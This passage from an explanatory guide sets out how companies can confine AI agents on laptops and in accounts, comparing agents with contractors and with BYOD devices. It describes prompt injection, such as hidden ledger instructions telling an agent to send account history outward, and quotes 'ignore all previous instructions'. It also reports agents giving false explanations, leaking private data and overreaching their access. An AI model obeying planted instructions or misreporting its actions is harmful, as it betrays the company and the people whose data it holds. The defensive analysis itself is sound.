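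Privacy profiles work best for desktop applications. A coding agent that runs in the Mac's Terminal usually shares Terminal's permissions, so blocking the agent from the Documents folder also blocks the developer's own commands. Privacy profiles also don't cover the hidden folder that normally holds the SSH key. On a developer's Mac, a separate agent profile with a closed home folder protects more.

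In November, Microsoft added two Defender settings for Macs to Intune, "AI Agent Protection" and "AI Agent Network Inspection". Codex and Claude Desktop accept their managed settings through configuration profiles, so the agent makers' rules also work on Macs.

Privilege-management tools control which programs may run and which receive administrator rights. Companies often use them so that developers can install approved software without being administrators. Delinea's *Securing Local AI Agents* describes a product that can run an agent without administrator rights even if its user has them. The product can also grant extra rights for a limited time, and on Windows it can close the program when the time runs out. It can also stop an agent from starting a command line. That would suit an agent that only sorts the accountant's files, but a coding agent couldn't do much without a command line.

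One of Delinea's options stops an agent from creating local user accounts. This prevents an attacker from leaving a hidden account on the laptop, but it could also stop Codex from creating the accounts it needs for its stronger Windows sandbox, leaving it with the weaker one. IT should set up the sandbox before turning on the restriction, then check which sandbox Codex is using.

These tools have trouble with agents that aren't standalone programs. Many agents run as scripts inside Node.js, so the laptop shows only that Node.js is running. BeyondTrust recommends installing such agents in fixed locations and writing rules for those locations. Delinea warns that its file-blocking feature doesn't work on Node.js programs, and that its product can't identify which extension is running inside an editor or apply rules to individual programs inside Docker. Neither company's product will stop an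 agent that stays within its user's normal rights, so the employer still has to move the developer's production key.

### Local administrators, unmanaged laptops and personal accounts

Most of these controls work only if the employee can't change the laptop's settings, but an employee with local administrator rights often can. On Windows, for example, Claude Desktop reads its company settings from a part of the registry that administrators can edit. The management service may restore a changed setting at its next check, but the agent can work without the limit until then.

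An employee may also accidentally give an agent the rights to do this. In a Windows administrator account, approving the request takes one click, and the request seems reasonable because the user has just asked the agent to do something. Removing local administrator rights is the first step because it makes most of the other settings harder to undo.

An unmanaged laptop receives no settings and reports no inventory. If the developer runs a forbidden agent on a personal computer, Intune can't find it. Conditional access can still block that computer from company email and files if the company requires a compliant device for each service. This doesn't help if the developer has copied the repository and the SSH key to that computer. A company can reduce this risk by making its servers accept connections only from its own network, or by issuing keys that can't leave the managed laptop.

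Personal agent accounts are a problem even on a well-managed laptop. The settings that an owner makes on Anthropic's website are tied to the company account, so they don't apply if the developer signs in to Claude with a personal one. The same is true of the requirements that Codex fetches from the cloud for business accounts. The company also loses its records of the session, and the code goes to the model provider under the developer's personal agreement.

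Anthropic lets an Enterprise owner block personal accounts without device management, but the block is weak. It starts only after someone has signed in to the company's organisation on that computer, it ends if nobody does so for 30 days, and anyone using the computer can remove it. The `forceLoginOrgUUID` setting, delivered through device management, applies from the first sign-in. It covers only the desktop application, so the company also has to decide whether employees may use personal accounts on Claude's website.

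Blocking every unapproved agent is a lot of work, and new ones appear every month. Employees have less reason to look for an unapproved agent if the company gives them one that can do the job. For the developer, that could be Copilot CLI or Codex, already installed, with access to the repository and a staging key, and within the limits IT has set.

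## Contractor laptops, employee devices and agents compared

A company without a policy for AI agents can adapt its existing rules for computers it only partly trusts. The obvious candidate is the policy for contractors' laptops, because a contractor, like an agent, is an outsider who needs limited access for a limited time. Most of that policy transfers well. The rules for employees' own phones could give an agent far too much access, even though they look just as suitable.

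### Three existing policies

*Guide to Enterprise Telework, Remote Access, and Bring Your Own Device Security* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers devices controlled by the organisation, devices owned by employees, and devices controlled by contractors or other outside firms. It advises organisations to give the most access to the devices they control most. In its example, government-issued computers in the office can open everything, including personnel records. At home, they can still open the financial system but not personnel records or intellectual property. Employees' own devices and contractors' devices get only email and calendars, and a computer in an internet café gets no access.

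The company owns the laptop it issues to an employee, so it can choose the settings, install security software and inspect the files. *Guidelines for Managing the Security of Mobile Devices in the Enterprise* (Howell, Franklin and colleagues, 2023), also from NIST, covers phones and tablets but not laptops, though its account of ownership suits both. Even if a company allows some private use, the information on its device belongs to the company, and employees should know this. When the employee leaves, the company closes the account, takes the laptop back and wipes it.

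Under a bring-your-own-device (BYOD) policy, the employee owns the device. The company usually keeps its email and documents in a work profile, a protected area separate from the employee's personal apps, and can stop people from copying text out of it. The IT department can also require a screen lock or check whether someone has tampered with the phone. Administrators may be able to see the phone's location or wipe it completely, but Howell and colleagues warn that wiping data the company doesn't own can cause legal trouble. The company should therefore remove only the work profile when the employee leaves.

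A contractor's laptop belongs to the contractor or their employer, who also maintains it. The company can check some settings when the laptop connects and put other requirements in the contract. Souppaya and Scarfone note that such agreements generally can't be enforced automatically, so an infected laptop may connect anyway. The US government's standard for outside staff, reproduced in FedRAMP's *Personnel Security*, calls for written security requirements and checks that suppliers follow them. It also requires suppliers to tell the organisation when somebody with a login leaves. A contractor's access should also have an end date. Microsoft's *Govern access for external users in entitlement management* gives the example of 180 days, after which the system removes access unless someone extends it.

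Many contractors need more than email and a calendar. For sensitive work, Souppaya and Scarfone suggest keeping the data on a server that people connect to, or lending them a device that the company wipes before and after use. An agent on a Cloud PC is much like a contractor working on such a server.

### Applying the contractor policy to an agent

Suppose the 300-person company takes its contractor policy and applies each part to the agent that fixes the invoice page.

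A contractor normally has a sponsor, an employee who answers for the contractor's access. In Microsoft's Entra login service, an employee who invites a guest without naming a sponsor becomes the sponsor, according to *Sponsors field for B2B users*. Agents have stricter rules. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* states that nobody can create an agent identity without a human sponsor. The sponsor can disable or delete the agent, whereas a guest's sponsor can only request access for the guest and take part in approvals. A separate technical owner can manage the agent's credentials, so the sponsor doesn't need administrator rights.

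For the invoice page, the team leader could be the sponsor and the developer the owner. Microsoft also accepts certain groups as sponsors, but one named person with a deputy is better, because in a group of 20 everyone may assume that somebody else is paying attention. An agent profile that someone creates by hand on a laptop doesn't appear in Entra, so the company has to record its sponsor elsewhere, even if only in a spreadsheet.

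The contractor's written scope describes the work and the systems it requires. For agents, Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs from Anthropic's deputy security chief, suggests four questions that could form the outline of a scope:

| Question | Answer for the invoice page |
|---|---|
| What might the agent read that an attacker could have written? | Customers' bug reports and downloaded software packages |
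| What can it do, and on whose behalf? | Change its clone of the repository and run tests, for the developer |
| How much damage could it do? | Leak the code, damage the clone and break the staging system |
| What will the company be able to see? | The agent's commands, file changes and outgoing connections |

A contractor can read a written scope and keep to it, but an agent given the same text may stray from it, so someone has to turn each line into a permission. For a company that most fears losing its production database, Clinton recommends removing the delete action from the agent's tools. This works for a connector with a fixed list of actions, but an agent with access to a command line or an engineer's browser might still find a way to delete the database.

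The agent also needs its own account. Souppaya and Scarfone already recommended a separate account with limited rights for each person using a work computer at home. Howell and colleagues add that people who share an account all get the same access and can deny responsibility for what happened. The same confusion arises when several agents share a login, and it can grow quickly because a company can start 100 copies of an agent in minutes. An essay published by O'Reilly recommends a separate identity for every running copy, though its author's company, Redpanda, sells software in this field. For one agent on one laptop, an agent profile with its own logins is enough.

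Souppaya and Scarfone strongly encourage companies to put outside devices on a separate network that gives them no more access than they would have from home. They think contractors' devices often don't need this because contracts and technical checks already cover them. A company shouldn't extend that exception to agents, because they aren't bound by contracts. If an agent has its own computer, the separate network may be enough. An agent that runs under its own account on an employee's laptop shares the laptop's connection, so it needs a firewall rule for that account instead.

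A 180-day expiry is much too long for a task that may take an afternoon. In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that a credential should expire when the task ends, often within minutes. That requires a system that issues credentials automatically. A company without one could set the staging login to expire each evening and have the sponsor renew the agent profile monthly.

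Logging is the easiest control to carry over to agents. Microsoft's audit logs include what guests do, and Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes a filter that separates agents' sign-ins from everyone else's. The filter misses an agent that signs in as the developer. It also covers only sign-ins to company services, so the company needs security software on the laptop to record which local files the agent changed.

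Removal needs more thought, because nobody outside the company will tell it when the agent has finished. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PS-7 Third-party Personnel Security* explains that a supplier's notice of departing staff ensures that the organisation cancels their logins. A developer may finish the invoice page, start something else and forget the agent's profile. Microsoft warns that dormant agents can keep their access long after anyone needs them. The company should therefore review the agent whenever a task closes or its sponsor changes jobs. To remove it, someone has to stop its scheduled tasks, cancel its logins and delete the profile.

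The loaner laptop is a good model for agent profiles. If the company builds a fresh profile for each project and deletes it afterwards, a forgotten key or a planted instruction can't carry over to the next project.

### All four policies together

| | Company-issued laptop | Employee's own device | Contractor's device | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | The company | The employee | The contractor or their employer | Usually the company owns the computer, and a supplier provides the agent |
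| Who answers for it? | The employee | The employee | The contractor, with a sponsor inside the company | The sponsor, and whoever gives it a task |
| What may it reach? | The systems that the job requires | Email, calendar and perhaps a few work apps | Email, calendar and whatever the contract covers | The files and logins for one task |
| Which network may it use? | The internal network | A separate one | A separate one, unless contracts and checks are sufficient | Approved addresses only |
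| Who may inspect it? | The company | The company, but only the work profile and some settings | Its owner, though the company can check some settings | The company, with care for employees' data in the logs |
| What does the boundary do? | Keeps outsiders out | Keeps company data in | Limits what an outsider can reach | Keeps the agent in |
| How does access end? | The company closes the account and wipes the laptop | The company removes the work profile | The login expires or the company cancels it | The company cancels the logins and deletes the profile |
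| What deters misuse? | Job, reputation and the law | Job, reputation and the law | Contract, reputation and the law | Nothing that the agent stands to lose |

The last column describes an agent that the company has confined. An agent that runs as the employee has all the access of the company-issued laptop without the deterrents that make that access tolerable.

### Why BYOD settings may protect the wrong side

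A BYOD work profile and an agent profile both divide one device into two parts, but the same settings may not suit both because they protect opposite sides of the boundary. A work profile on an employee's phone protects the trusted apps inside it from the personal apps outside, whereas an agent profile protects everything outside it from the agent inside.

Suppose the company adds an agent to the work profile on the accountant's phone, alongside the company email and the invoices. The profile stops the accountant from pasting an invoice into a personal chat app, but it may not stop the agent from reading the mailbox, because the agent and the mailbox are both inside the trusted profile. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to email the invoices to a stranger, it can send them from the company's email app, so the data never passes through a personal app.

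Remote removal has the same problem. When the company removes a work profile, it deletes company data and leaves personal apps alone, so an agent installed as a personal app stays on the phone. After an incident with an agent, the company usually wants to delete the agent's files and logins and keep company documents.

Virtual machines (VMs) are better at protecting a computer from the code inside them than at protecting that code from the computer. Souppaya and Scarfone describe how a company can give employees a ready-made VM, containing the company's software and settings, to run on their home computers. They warn that this works only as long as the home computer has no malware that attacks the VM. Claude Cowork's local VM is meant to protect the computer instead. A program inside a VM has to escape before it can attack the computer, whereas a program on the computer may be able to control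 the VM directly, as Armadin's did with Cowork.

If employees use agents for work on their own computers, the company needs one boundary to keep company files away from personal apps and another to keep the agent away from the employee's personal files and any company files it doesn't need. Few companies could set this up reliably on hardware they don't own. It's simpler to let the employee connect from the personal computer to a company-run machine where the agent works.

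Some BYOD rules are still useful for agents. The separate network suits an agent's computer, and so does the gradual response that Howell and colleagues recommend. In that response, the company first warns the user, then suspends access for perhaps a day, and removes apps or wipes the device only if the problem continues. For an agent, it's better to start with the suspension, because its sponsor might not read a warning for hours while the agent keeps working.

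### The agent has no privacy, but its users do

Much of a BYOD policy is meant to protect the employee's privacy. The company has to stay out of private messages and photographs, and Howell and colleagues recommend telling employees which personal information it collects. An agent has no such claim to privacy, so the company can read every file in the agent profile, copy the agent's memory and record its screen at any time.

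The resulting records may still contain a lot about employees. The accountant might ask the agent to help with a letter about sick leave, or complain to it about a manager. A screenshot might include a colleague's salary. If the company records everything because it regards the agent as software, it may end up monitoring its staff much more closely than its BYOD policy allows.

Clinton advises companies to settle any privacy questions before they turn on Cowork's activity stream. Clinton wrote in July 2026 that the stream included prompt text by default. That default has since changed, so a company that set up logging in the summer should check its settings.

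Experts disagree about how much of an agent's activity to record. The O'Reilly essay calls for complete transcripts, including every input, tool call and response, because nobody can trace a model's reasoning afterwards the way a programmer traces a fault in ordinary code. It argues that storage costs little compared with running the model. Silverlock thinks logs can be useful without capturing every prompt and response. They can instead record whether the agent read, changed or deleted data, how much data it touched, who asked for the work, and whether the system allowed it.

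For an office agent, Silverlock's approach is a better default. A list of actions would show that the accountant's agent opened 400 invoices and tried to contact an unknown address, which is enough to raise an alarm without anyone reading the accountant's prompts. But an investigator might not be able to tell from the list why the agent did this, and would then need the full transcript. The company could keep transcripts for a short period in a separate store and open them only for an investigation, with a second person's approval. The O'Reilly essay also calls for access controls and retention limits on transcripts, and mentions the right to erasure under European data protection law.

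The employee should know about all this beforehand. A notice in the agent's window that the company may read the conversation would do more good than a paragraph in the staff handbook.

### Where the contractor analogy breaks down

The contractor analogy holds for limited trust and planned removal. A contractor starts with no access, gets only what the job requires, and loses it when the job ends. Employees tend to accumulate access over the years, so contractor access is a much better starting point for an agent.

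The comparison between contractors and agents is weaker on deterrence. A contractor who copies the customer database could lose the contract and their reputation, and might be sued or prosecuted. According to the O'Reilly essay, these pressures also encourage people to tell the truth when something goes wrong, whereas an agent asked why it deleted a file may give a confident but false explanation. The company may have a legal claim against the agent's supplier, but this doesn't restrain the agent while it is working.

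Companies also know more about the people they take on than about the agents they use. In VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article sponsored by Cisco, Cisco's Matt Caulfield lists the interviews, background checks and identity checks that come before a person starts work, and concludes, "We hire agents in minutes." A company can partly make up for this by testing an agent on sample data, which is easier than testing a contractor because the agent can run the same task 50 times. But if the sample documents are all harmless, the company learns little about how the agent will respond to a hostile one.

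Any contractor rule that depends on a promise needs a technical replacement for agents. If the contract forbids copying customer records, the agent's login shouldn't give it access to them.

Agents can also act faster than people. Clinton cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, that found organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. Silverlock notes that an agent could read a database table and send it away before a monitoring system designed for people had finished collecting its sample. A quarterly access review, common for staff, would come far too late.

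Silverlock proposes a control fast enough for this, which takes permissions away as an agent reads sensitive data. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with the company's ledgers:

1. At the start, the agent may fetch the report, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a short summary to the finance team.
2. The agent requests the report. The control system recognises it as sensitive and holds it back.
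3. The system removes the agent's access to the processor and the support desk, and waits until every part of the system has confirmed the change.
4. The agent receives the report and reads the ledgers. One contains a hidden instruction to attach the full account history to a support case.
5. The agent tries to obey, but it can no longer open a support case. It can still post the summary, which has room only for a status and some totals.

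The accountant's invoice-matching agent could work under a similar rule, but the rule would also block legitimate work, such as asking the processor about an error in the report. Silverlock accepts this and would require someone to start a new task with fresh permissions. The method also can't stop leaks through a destination that remains approved, which is why the summary has no space for free text.

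An agent may also obey text that it was only supposed to read. The O'Reilly essay compares prompt injection to a stranger handing an employee a note that says to ignore all previous instructions, except that the note works on an agent. People can be tricked too. Souppaya and Scarfone rank training against phishing among the most important protections for remote workers, and Anthropic thought that a human contractor would also have run the script from its February exercise. Still, a contractor who was reading a ledger and found an order to send the account history to someone would probably ask about it. An agent may carry out the order, and the same text may work on every other copy of that agent.

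Agents can also become more capable without anyone changing their access. Anthropic has an agent that helps with security incidents by reading logs, posting in Slack and drafting reports. In November 2025, the company upgraded the agent's model from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that no human had arrived, and asked another agent over Slack to write a fix. Clinton says a person reviewed the fix before it went live, so the existing limits held. A company would normally vet a contractor's replacement, and it should likewise review an agent's scope when it upgrades the model.

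### Who answers for what an agent does

Clinton describes two clear cases. An agent that does one job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, has its own service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. An employee who uses Cowork on a laptop works with their own credentials and is accountable for the result, as they are for anything else they do with those credentials. Between these cases are agents that act under an employee's identity in systems the employee isn't watching. Clinton calls accountability for these agents ambiguous and warns that this ambiguity leads to incidents nobody can explain.

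There is a good case for holding the employee accountable for an agent's mistakes. The employee chooses the task, knows what the result should look like and can stop the agent. The company needs no new accounts, and people who have to answer for an agent's mistakes are less likely to give it careless instructions.

But accountability doesn't reduce what the agent can open. Even a conscientious employee may approve a dangerous command, as most of Anthropic's testers did. If a hidden instruction caused the harm, the logs could still show only the accountant's name, and blaming the accountant would be unfair. Clinton also asks companies to make sure they can tell an agent's actions from its user's.

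The same product can also make it clear who is in charge in one use and unclear in another. There is little doubt when the accountant watches Cowork match invoices. It is less clear if the accountant schedules the job for every night, because Cowork may then use the same accounts while the accountant is asleep.

Silverlock argues that access rules built for people need to change. Over the past decade, many companies have adopted Google's BeyondCorp approach, which grants access according to who the user is and whether the device is healthy instead of which network the request comes from. Conditional access applies the same idea, which assumes that a person is using the device and working at human speed. An agent on a healthy laptop with the accountant's login passes every check, even if it is following an attacker's instructions. Silverlock would therefore check each action against the agent's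 identity, its task and the sensitive data it has already read.

Others also want each agent to have its own identity. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) summarises discussions at an event held by SailPoint, which sells identity software. The recommendations included giving each agent a human owner and granting access only when the agent needs it. Cisco, Redpanda and Cloudflare also sell products in this area, and Anthropic sells an agent that works with employees' own logins, so none of these companies, including SailPoint, is neutral.

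An agent with a separate identity can still do damage if it has too much access. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that a hurried team connects to an existing service account with broad rights. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has awarded contracts without competition and changed suppliers' bank details. It wasn't using any employee's login, but it had no named sponsor and far more access than it needed. The agent would have done less damage using an accountant's personal login with narrower rights.

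The O'Reilly essay offers a sensible middle way in which the agent carries both its own identity and that of the person it is working for. It compares the agent to an escorted visitor, who can enter only rooms open to both visitor and escort. An agent limited to reading this quarter's invoices couldn't read older ones or approve payments, even when working for an accountant who can do both. The logs would name both the agent and the accountant.

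Technical standards exist for passing on both identities, but according to the essay, most systems in use don't support this. A company can get some of the benefit by giving the agent a separate login for each service and recording who started each task. This is worth the effort for an agent that works overnight or can change important records. For a ten-minute job that the accountant watches, the accountant's own login may be acceptable if the agent can only prepare drafts.

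It also makes sense to hold the person who gives the agent a task responsible for the instructions, and the sponsor responsible for the agent's access. If a developer tells the agent to delete the wrong test database, the developer is at fault. If the agent could delete the production database while fixing an invoice page, the sponsor and the IT department are more responsible.

Keeping one user's information from another remains an unsolved problem for shared agents. Suppose an accountant and a developer share an agent in the company's chat system, and only the accountant may see salaries. The agent reads the salary file to answer the accountant, and the developer then asks why the department is over budget. A helpful answer might reveal somebody's pay. Silverlock cites a test of simulated office work in which agents violated privacy in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and finds no widely used system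 that prevents this from start to finish. For now, a shared agent should have access only to information that all its users may see, even though this makes it less useful to the accountant.
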